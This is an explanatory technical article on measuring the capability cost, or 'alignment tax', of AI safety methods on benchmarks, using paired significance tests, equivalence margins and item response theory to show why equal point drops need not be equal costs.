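# Putting AI Safety and Capability Tradeoffs on a Common Measurement Scale

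## What a claimed two-point cost says, and what it leaves out

Capability cost is the loss in task performance that a safety method causes, compared with a stated baseline. The method may be training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, training that makes its stated confidence more accurate, or a design whose inner workings people can inspect. Task performance usually means a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers more often call the loss an alignment tax or a safety tax. Wiktionary traces *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

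The older names cover more than lost performance. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also counts developer time and extra computing power, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates performance taxes from development costs and delays in deployment. Only performance taxes are a capability cost. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, uses the term in this narrower sense, to mean the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target. The target needs to be fixed because two methods that each lower capability by two points are hardly equivalent if one improves safety far more.

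Some definitions assume that safety training always reduces performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the alignment tax and the safety tax as the same thing and defines it as performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice". But whether a method reduces performance has to be measured, and Canale cites earlier work in which training on human feedback lowered the scores of smaller models and raised those of larger ones.

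Papers and guides mostly state the loss in capability in points, meaning percentage points of benchmark score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to stop training when the drop passes an acceptable threshold, typically 2–5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Such a rule assumes that a given drop means much the same thing wherever it occurs.

### Three costs of two points

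In the first of three invented cases, a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and its maths score falls by two points. In the second, a developer trains a model to report its confidence more accurately, and its score on a knowledge test falls by two points. In the third, a developer builds a model with an interpretable design, and it scores two points lower on coding than a conventional model would.

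| Safety method | Benchmark | Items | Baseline score | Score with the method | Net items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Maths | 500 | 95% | 93% | 10 |
| Calibration training | Knowledge | 2,000 | 71% | 69% | 40 |
| Interpretable design | Coding | 200 | 52% | 50% | 4 |

An item is one question or task. The three methods lower the score by the same number of points, but the rest of the table gives some reasons to hesitate before calling them equal.

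The evaluator calculates the maths score by running the model on all 500 items and dividing the number of correct answers by 500. Every item carries equal weight, which *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes as the most common arrangement in educational testing too. A language model can answer the same question differently on a second run, so *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for safety training of reasoning models, defines performance as an average over both the prompts and the answers sampled for each prompt.

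An average score doesn't show which items changed. A net loss of ten maths items may be ten problems that the baseline solved and the trained model now fails, or thirty lost and twenty gained. Some items may also be unable to show a difference between models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that twelve models gave identical answers to 148 of the 406 items in a benchmark on Indian financial regulation. A two-point difference on that benchmark is about eight items. Between any of those twelve models, all eight must come from the other 258 items, where they amount to about three points. Such identically answered items shrink every score difference, and their share varies between benchmarks.

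Models with the same average score can also differ in reliability. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) estimated how often models answer a question correctly across different formulations of it. On BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software tools, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average, but GPT-5.4-Mini answered more questions reliably and could answer fewer at all. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs it to succeed every time or only once, and a two-point change in the average doesn't settle that.

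### What the baseline does to the number

The usual definition is a subtraction:

capability cost = baseline score − score with the safety method

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the pre-trained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score on one evaluation suite. Sun, Liu and colleagues make the same subtraction but set the tax to zero whenever the score rises, while Leike counts a rise as a negative tax. If a method gains two points on one benchmark and loses two on another, the average cost is zero under Leike's convention and one point under Sun, Liu and colleagues' convention.

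A baseline should be the same model, trained and run in the same way except for the safety method. Developers often use whatever model they had before safety training, which is convenient but attributes the effects of any other changes made since then to the safety method. Sun, Zhang and colleagues study interference between safety training and earlier skills, and they acknowledge that data curation, optimizer settings, refusal tuning and benchmark sensitivity can also contribute to the measured drop in performance.

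A claimed cost can also be too low, as *SAVeR²* shows. Its training mixes safety data with reasoning data. Sun, Liu and colleagues measure the overall tax by comparing the finished model with the starting model, but they derive the effect of a single training step by comparing it with a step on reasoning data alone. Suppose a model starts at 70%, ends at 72% after mixed training, and would have reached 74% with reasoning data only. The tax is zero when measured against the starting model, but the safety component's capability cost is two points, the gap between mixed and reasoning-only training.

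The interpretable design in the hypothetical coding case has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone has to train a conventional model on the same data with the same computing power. Otherwise, the two-point difference may only reflect a smaller training budget.

### Why equal points need not be equal costs

Even with a good baseline, a two-point drop is hard to interpret for three reasons. First, a point reflects a different change in capability at different score levels, because scores tend to rise along an S-shaped curve as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds this curve into its statistical model. Second, saturated tests hide losses because top models score so near the ceiling that the test barely separates them. A study reviewed in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Third,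 nobody matched the different tests in difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that 70% on one set of logical-reasoning benchmarks need not mean more capability than 50% on another.

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about two points on MMLU (71.39 to 69.31) but by almost 17 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (82.22 to 65.50).

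*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) provides terms for this difficulty. It classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale records only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, where a mineral at 7 is harder than one at 6, but the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. Any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work as well.

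On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts everywhere on the scale. A rise from 10 to 12 degrees is the same size as a rise from 30 to 32, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 3.6 degrees. Because the zero is a convention, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

According to Stevens, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values. Squaring the invented scores, written as fractions, keeps the models in the same order, but the maths loss becomes 0.95² − 0.93², or 0.038, and the coding loss becomes 0.52² − 0.50², or 0.020. The two losses were equal before squaring, and now the maths loss is nearly twice the coding loss. A ranking of the models gives no reason to prefer the original scores to their squares.

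Whether benchmark scores fail the check depends on what they are supposed to measure. Moses sets out two readings: a score has equal steps as a count of right answers, but is usually only ordinal as a measure of some underlying ability. Stevens allowed a practical defence of averaging ordinal numbers, which is that the results are often useful, but he added that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. This matters for a claim that two safety methods reduce capability by the same amount, because with unequal steps, equal drops in score can reflect different losses of ability.

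### Log-odds, ability and difficulty

One way to reduce the ceiling effect is to replace the chance of success with its odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 95% chance of success is odds of 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds and is measured in logits. A 50% chance is 0 logits, 95% is 2.94, and 5% is −2.94. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 from any starting point.

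The three invented two-point drops differ in size when measured in logits. The drop from 95% to 93% on maths is 0.36 logits, from 71% to 69% on knowledge is 0.10, and from 52% to 50% on coding is 0.08, so the maths drop is more than four times the coding drop. These figures are rough because they treat all the items in a benchmark as equally hard.

Item response theory drops that assumption. It is a family of statistical models, developed for educational and psychological tests, that estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of items together from a table of right and wrong answers. For AI benchmarks the test-takers are the models. The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, has one parameter per item:

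P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and an item's difficulty are positions on the same scale. The log-odds of a right answer are the ability minus the difficulty, so when the two are equal, the model has a one-half chance of answering correctly.

A baseline model of ability 2.0 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 1.0 correctly, because the gap is 1.0 and 1/(1 + exp(−1.0)) is 0.73. If safety training lowers the model's ability to 1.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the chance falls to 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. This half-logit loss of ability lowers the chance by eleven points. On a much easier item, of difficulty −2.0, it lowers the chance by only about one point, from 98.2% to 97.1%. A benchmark full of easy items would therefore show only a small drop in score after this safety training.

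The data do not determine where the scale's zero is, because adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. Analysts have to agree on a zero, much as they do for temperature. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) also show in *Item Response Theory* that if the chance of success on every item rises with ability, the expected total score rises too. Expected score and ability then rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ.

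In the one-parameter model, two test-takers who get the same number of items right on the same test receive the same ability estimate, whichever items they got right. Richer models give each item its own discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, so the estimate also depends on which items were answered correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) scores language models on this kind of ability scale instead of by accuracy, and suggests that this could delay saturation because hard items still separate strong models.

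Whether logits of ability form an interval scale is open to dispute. According to Moses, the one-parameter model has the better theoretical claim because its items keep the same order of difficulty at every level of ability, but it often fits real answers worse than richer models do. In the richer models, item curves can cross, so that one item is harder for weak test-takers and another is harder for strong ones, which makes equal intervals harder to defend. A cost in logits therefore depends on the choice of scale. There are reasons for that choice, whereas there are none for treating raw points from unrelated tests as a common scale, but another analyst could choose differently.

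In educational testing, linking is any method that places results from different tests on one scale. Equating is the strictest kind of linking, and it lets people use scores from two versions of a test interchangeably. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of two students who compete for a scholarship after taking different versions of a test, where the higher scorer may simply have had the easier version. Equating can correct for this difference in difficulty but not for a difference in content, so it cannot convert two points on a maths test into points on a coding test.

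Comparing three two-point costs starts with stating each difference exactly, checking that it exceeds the noise, and working out what a point represents at that score on that benchmark. If item-level answers are available, the next step is to estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties, and to link the benchmarks through shared items or models. The analyst then checks that the safety method did not change what the test measures, for instance by making the model refuse harmless questions that it could answer, and measures the safety gain separately on its own scale. It is worth converting the cost into computing power or time only after these steps, as Leike proposed with the extra computation needed to recover the lost performance. The analyst can then repeat the comparison on another defensible scale to see whether the ranking of the three methods holds.

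## State the difference exactly and check that it exceeds the noise

In the invented maths case, the two-point drop is a net loss of ten problems out of 500. Before converting that loss into logits or computing power, the evaluator has to state which two models were compared and under what conditions, and show that chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop.

### What to fix before measuring

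The table gives a full set of conditions for the maths case. Other values would also work, as long as the evaluator chooses them beforehand and applies them to both models.

| Condition | Example for the maths case |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The same starting model and further training, without the refusal examples |
| Safety level | The trained model complies with at most 5% of a named set of harmful requests |
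| Prompts and tools | One prompt template, no calculator, one rule for extracting the final answer |
| Token budget | At most 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem |
| Refusals | Count as wrong, with their number given separately |
| Runs | Three training runs of each model, four sampled answers per problem |

Some of these choices can affect the score more than the safety method does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored one model's answers to GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, with two rules for extracting the final answer. The same answers scored 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the flexible one. The model often wrote a dollar sign before the number, and the strict rule rejected it. A safety method that changed only the formatting of answers could therefore appear to lower accuracy by thirty points.

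The token budget can create a similar loss. If safety training makes a model reason longer, a tight limit will cut off some answers. Users with the same limit would have that loss too, but users with a looser one might not.

Published scores are often measured under different conditions. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks and found conflicting evaluation protocols within 38 of them. The difference between two published scores can therefore reflect a difference in protocol.

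### Cost at a fixed safety level

Developers can usually apply a safety method more or less strongly, and the capability loss can vary with the strength. Suppose method A loses two capability points when it brings harmful compliance down to 5% and four points when it brings it down to 2%. Method B loses 2.5 points at 5% and three at 2%. Method A therefore loses less than method B at the 5% target but more at the 2% target. To compare them, a developer has to train with each method at several strengths and measure both losses at the same target.

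Canale treats capability cost at a fixed safety target as one form of *alignment burden*. The burden is how much of a resource a method needs to bring a model from a starting point to a safety target, with the resource, method, starting point and model's capability all specified. The target consists of an evaluation and a tolerated rate of violations. Canale proposes three measures of burden: the number of failures that testers find with a fixed budget, the training data or computing power needed to reach the target, and the capability cost, which can be negative. The proposed protocol also limits refusals of harmless requests, so that a model cannot meet the target by refusing everything.

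Canale's two preregistered studies measured effort, not loss of capability. One reanalysed data on text classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs. The computing power needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, more slowly than model size itself. The other study trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct several kinds of bad answer. The corresponding exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power. The result for sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) was too uncertain to classify.

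Both studies used capability only as a constraint. In the Qwen2.5 study, a model counted as having reached the target only if its MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting value. Any loss within that limit counted the same, so the exponents don't show how much capability the successful runs lost. The constraint did affect the smallest model, which met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions.

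The result also depends on each model's starting rate. Larger models gave fewer false answers before any correction, so they needed a smaller reduction to reach a fixed 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57 under otherwise matched rules. A claim about the burden of safety training should therefore include the violation rate before and after training.

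### These items, or all items like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar items.

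The average score can estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same item differently next time. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another 500 problems might have been easier or harder. Wang (2025) calls the first source prediction noise and the second data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Their variances add up to the total variance.

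Suppose a model always solves the same 250 of 500 problems and fails the rest. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, but as an estimate of generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on new problems, that 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points. A second model has an even chance of solving each problem. Its score on one run also has a standard error of 2.2 points, but averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.7. Ten runs of the first model would give identical scores, so the standard error of its generalized accuracy would stay at 2.2 points. For this reason, Wang objects to error bars based only on repeated runs on the same problems.

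The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, suits generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, it gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running several trials per item gives a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each language model's ability while treating item difficulties as random draws from a population. They tested it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it required more assumptions about the data. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

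Most people who want to know how much a safety method reduces capability care about maths problems in general, so generalized accuracy is usually the right choice. Benchmark accuracy is right when the specific items matter, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public.

### A paired comparison

Both models in the maths case answered the same 500 problems, so the evaluator can compare them problem by problem. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to this kind of comparison. The test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other failed, because the rest don't show which model is better.

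Suppose the safety-trained model loses 30 answers that the baseline had right and gains 20 that it had wrong. Then:

drop = (lost − gained) / items = (30 − 20) / 500 = 0.020

standard error = √[(share changed − drop²) / items] = √[(0.10 − 0.0004) / 500] = 0.014

The drop is 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8, so it includes zero. An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If safety training made no difference, each of the 50 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and 30 or more would be losses about 10% of the time.

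If the model had lost ten answers and gained none, the drop would still be 2.0 points, but the standard error would be 0.6 points and the interval would run from a loss of 0.8 to 3.2 points. All ten changes would be losses by chance about once in a thousand times.

Pairing usually makes the comparison more precise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when two models each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of items. The benefit is much smaller in the maths case, where the unpaired standard error would be 1.5 points instead of 1.4. This is because even two models with unrelated errors would disagree on only about 11% of problems if they scored 95% and 93%.

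Some answers change between runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B with the same command and found that 1.3% of the marks changed. Software or hardware changes that should in theory have no effect altered up to 2.8%. Compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to run, differed from the original on 4% to 13% of items. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 public evaluations and found that the median share of changed marks was 12%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. A reasonable planning assumption is therefore that 10% of marks will change, though safety training could change more or fewer.

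The share of changed answers also determines how many items an evaluator needs. Power is the chance that a test detects a real loss of a given size. For 80% power to detect a two-point loss, with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

items needed = share changed × [(1.96 + 0.84) / drop]² = 0.10 × (2.80 / 0.02)² = 1,960

With only 500 items, the power is about 29%, so roughly seven in ten such evaluations would miss a real two-point drop. Detecting a one-point drop would take 7,840 items, four times as many as a two-point drop requires.

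If 10% of answers changed in each of the three invented cases, the equal drops would come with very different uncertainty:

| Benchmark | Items | Lost | Gained | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 500 | 30 | 20 | 1.4 points | loss of 4.8 to gain of 0.8 |
| Knowledge | 2,000 | 120 | 80 | 0.7 points | loss of 3.4 to loss of 0.6 |
| Coding | 200 | 12 | 8 | 2.2 points | loss of 6.4 to gain of 2.4 |

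Only the knowledge test gives good evidence of any loss. The coding row probably understates the noise, because it compares two separately trained models, which are likely to disagree on more than 10% of tasks.

When more items are hard to find, sampling more answers per item can help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. Pairing the models and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

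These formulas treat the items as independent, but many benchmarks contain variants of the same question. The 2,000 sycophancy items in Canale's study came from only 55 questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

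### Other training runs and other benchmarks

A paired test on two trained models can show that they differ, but not that the safety method caused the difference, because retraining the same model with another random seed might also change the score. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a paired analysis found a significant difference between two training runs that differed only in their seed. Canale had a more extreme case with sycophancy in the 72-billion-parameter model. One run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 training examples to reach the safety target, while two later runs with other seeds needed between 128 and 256.

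Singh measured this kind of variation for compression methods that use a small sample of text to decide how to shrink a model. Drawing a different sample reversed the ranking of two compression methods in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. For one model on GSM8K, the standard deviation of scores across samples was 1.9 points, more than the 1.4-point standard error from using 1,000 problems.

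Suppose the drop in the maths score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Combining the two sources of error gives a standard error of √(1.4² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, and the interval for a single run widens to between a loss of 6.0 points and a gain of 2.0. Increasing the test to 2,000 problems would only reduce the standard error to 1.7. At that stage, the developer gains more from training the models again, and needs at least two runs to estimate the variation between them.

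Testing many benchmarks raises the chance of a false positive. If a safety method has no effect on any of 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the 5% level. Selective reporting can also hide a real loss in capability, even when every published number is accurate. If the true loss is two points on each of ten benchmarks, with a standard error of 1.4 points, the three most favourable results will show an average loss of only about half a point.

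Readers usually see only part of the results. In Lin and Lin's collection, developers reported results for 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Many gaps will have innocent explanations, such as a benchmark that came out after the model, but the published table doesn't show which ones do.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply Holm's correction to every comparison the user runs. The smallest p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) must be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest must be below 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. The number of comparisons grows quickly when several safety methods share a test. Six models, for example, make 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods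 for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore fits one statistical model to all the scores, with the paired test as a special case.

Such corrections guard against false reports of a loss, but they also make real losses harder to detect, which suits a developer who hopes to report no loss. Kübler and colleagues keep more statistical power by adding up the lost and gained answers across all benchmarks and running one test on the totals. With six benchmarks and 25,282 items, this test detected a 0.79-point drop in a compressed Llama model. It works best when the loss is spread across many benchmarks. For a loss that may be confined to one benchmark, they test the largest standardized drop and adjust for having selected it.

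### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no cost"

The maths result isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of more than four points. A developer might report that safety training caused no significant drop. A smaller test would be even less likely to produce a significant result, so treating non-significance as proof of no loss rewards developers for running weak evaluations.

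An equivalence test assumes that two models differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against a loss beyond the margin and one against a gain beyond it. At the 5% level, the models count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. In the maths case, that interval runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 0.3. With a margin of two points, this result doesn't establish equivalence, and it doesn't establish a loss either, because the interval includes zero.

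Inconclusive comparisons are common. Singh applied a two-point margin to the public evaluations of compressed models and found neither a detectable difference nor equivalence in 69% of the older ones and 78% of the newer ones. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

A gain in capability is no objection to a safety method, so it is often enough to test only whether the loss is smaller than the margin. This is a non-inferiority test. If 10% of answers change and the true cost is zero, it needs about 1,550 items for 80% power at a two-point margin:

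0.10 × [(1.645 + 0.84) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,550

The two-sided equivalence test needs about 2,140 items, because 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula. Singh's tables of required items use 0.84 for the two-sided test, which gives 60% power instead of the stated 80%. The tables list 2,164 items for MMLU, which is right for a non-inferiority test but should be about 3,000 for the two-sided test. All these numbers rise steeply if the true loss is tolerable but not zero. If the true loss is one point, showing that it is below two takes about 6,200 items.

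A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. The differences were all below five points and counted as equivalent under a ten-point margin. A difference of nearly five points would have failed the equivalence test if the margin had been two points.

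A small change in the margin can change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction error and found five equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore often pick the conclusion too. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, introduced a seven-point margin after its authors had inspected the main results, so it labelled the analysis exploratory. Before running either model, the evaluator should publish the margin for capability loss and explain why users could tolerate a loss of that size on that benchmark.

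## Work out what a point is worth on the benchmark used

A two-point margin allows a small loss of ability on some benchmarks and a large one on others. An analyst needs the expected-score curve to find out how large the loss is. This curve gives the average score that an item response model predicts at each level of ability, and a point represents less ability where the curve is steeper.

### The slope of the expected-score curve

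If all items are equally hard, the expected score is the chance p of solving any one of them, and the slope of the curve is p × (1 − p). At a score of 50%, the slope is 0.25, so two points are worth 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 logits. At 96%, the midpoint of a drop from 97% to 95%, the slope is only 0.038, so the same two points are worth about 0.52 logits. The slope changes slightly over that range, so the exact figure is 0.53.

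Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items. Take 300 items in three equal blocks, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. The slope is now the average of p × (1 − p) over all the items. A model of ability 0 has an 88% chance on the easy items, 50% on the middle ones and 12% on the hard ones, so its expected score is again 50%. But the slope is smaller:

slope = (0.105 + 0.250 + 0.105) / 3 = 0.153

Two points are therefore worth 0.02 / 0.153 = 0.13 logits, about 60% more than when all the items were equally hard. Scores on the easy and hard blocks change little when this model's ability changes slightly, so moving the total by six items takes a bigger change in ability.

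| Drop in score | Logits if all items are equally hard | Logits on the three-block benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 48% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 80% to 78% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 90% to 88% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 95% to 93% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 97% to 95% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 99% to 97% | 1.12 | 1.15 |

If the logit is an acceptable unit of ability, two points at the top of the table are worth roughly a tenth of two points at the bottom. The two columns nearly agree near the ceiling, where losing one logit multiplies the number of wrong answers by about 2.7 regardless of the mix of question difficulties. A drop from 97% to 95% raises the error rate from 3% to 5%, and the natural logarithm of 5/3 is 0.51, close to both entries. Comparing error rates is therefore a decent shortcut for scores in the high nineties.

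Converting to logits does not reduce noise. With each baseline held fixed and the items treated as equally hard, the interval for the maths drop runs from a loss of 0.72 logits to a gain of 0.18, and the interval for the knowledge drop runs from a loss of 0.16 to a loss of 0.03. The maths estimate is larger, but it is still weaker evidence of a drop because its interval includes zero.

### How the items are spread over difficulty

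The three-block example is a special case of a general argument in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper places every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treats a model's score as its average chance of success across the items. The difference between two models' scores is also an average, so it depends both on how the gap between the models varies with difficulty and on where the benchmark's items happen to fall on the scale.

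An evaluator may care about another mix of difficulties, such as the problems that users actually bring. Sun, Yu and colleagues call this the target distribution, and they prove a limit on how far the benchmark can mislead:

|difference on the benchmark − difference on the target| ≤ L × W

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to reproduce the target. L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the models changes with difficulty. If the difference on the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark must at least rank the two models correctly.

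For MATH-500, a set of competition problems, W is 0.164 when the target is an even spread. Suppose a safety method doesn't affect scores on the easiest problems but lowers them steadily more on harder ones, up to ten points on the hardest. Then L is 0.10 and the bound is 1.6 points. The average loss over an even spread is five points, so MATH-500 would show a loss between 3.4 and 6.6. If the loss is instead zero over most of the scale and then climbs to 20 points within a tenth of it, L is 2 and the bound is 33 points, which is too wide to rule out anything of interest. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for gradual losses. A version that allows for sampling error adds another six points for 500 items with four answers each, so it would make a poor error bar.

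Sun, Yu and colleagues show that the even spread is the safest default for someone who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ. They don't claim that it suits every purpose.

Their other theorem concerns gaps, which are stretches of the scale with no items. If a model's performance changes by some minimum amount across a band of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, the whole change may fall inside that gap. No test can then detect it more often than the test's false-positive rate, however many answers the evaluator samples. A band wider than the largest gap contains at least one item, so enough repeated answers will eventually reveal the change. The theorem is about gains during training, but swapping the two models gives the same result for losses. On the three-block benchmark, the largest gap is half the scale.

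In a one-parameter item response model, a fall in ability lowers the chance of success on every item, so it lowers the expected score even if the benchmark has no items at some difficulty levels. Those gaps matter when a single ability number doesn't describe the loss, for example when a safety method interferes only with problems of medium difficulty.

To see how common these problems are, Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. They ran 12 models, with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, on the 21 benchmarks of ordinary questions. For the four agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks with tools, they used published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for 15 to 66 models. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

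| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME24 (harder competition maths) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 675 | 0.064 | 0.048 |

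Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer. In AIME24, the five largest gaps together cover half the scale. These counts are slightly uncertain because the largest gap has a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 and several benchmarks are close to the threshold.

The choice of scale limits these figures more seriously. Sun, Yu and colleagues set each benchmark's easiest item at 0 and its hardest at 1, so a benchmark made up entirely of easy items can look perfectly even, and the lack of harder items never counts as a gap. Those missing items may be exactly the ones on which a safety method lowers a strong model's performance.

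The spread of item difficulty in a benchmark seems to affect how models compare. When Sun, Yu and colleagues removed items from the crowded parts of the difficulty range in eight maths benchmarks, the average rank correlation between each benchmark and the other seven rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Removing items at random made almost no difference. But more than half the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and the rankings covered only 12 models.

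### When only the hard items suffer

Suppose safety training halves the success rate on the hard block of the three-block benchmark, from 12% to 6%, and doesn't affect the other blocks. The total score falls by two points, the same drop a loss of 0.13 logits on every item would cause. But the loss on the hard items is 0.76 logits. If hard items made up 5% of the benchmark instead of a third, the same damage would lower the score by only 0.3 points, and few evaluators would notice.

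Scores for each band of difficulty can separate these cases, which a single score can't do. The analyst should sort the items into bands by other models' results. If the "hard" items are the ones the baseline got wrong, the safety-trained model can only match or beat the baseline on them, and chance alone will produce an apparent gain.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports a loss that appeared on two harder tests but not on an easy one, though the change was numerical compression, not a safety method. One compressed 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.17 points on AIME-120, 1.40 on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K, the easiest of the three. The AIME loss is five problems out of 120, so it is a noisy figure. The pattern doesn't prove that compression damaged only the harder skills, because an equal loss of ability on all problems would also be hardest to see on the easiest test.

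Results for safety training are more mixed. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of safety examples. Training on one set, STAR-1, largely preserved the model's performance on AIME but noticeably lowered its score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of hard science questions. Training on the other two sets reduced reasoning scores much further. In *Flexible Realignment*, the biggest loss was on GSM8K, although it is an easy test. Benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, so a harder test can usefully supplement an easy one but can't replace it.

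### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

A perfect model will score below 100% if the benchmark's answer key is wrong on some items, which the calculations so far have ignored. In the invented maths case, suppose that 20 of the 500 problems have wrong keys and neither model gets credit for them. Then only 5 of the baseline's 25 marked errors are real, and 15 of the safety-trained model's 35. On the 480 sound problems the models score 99.0% and 96.9%, a drop of 1.12 logits, which is about three times the 0.36 calculated from all 500.

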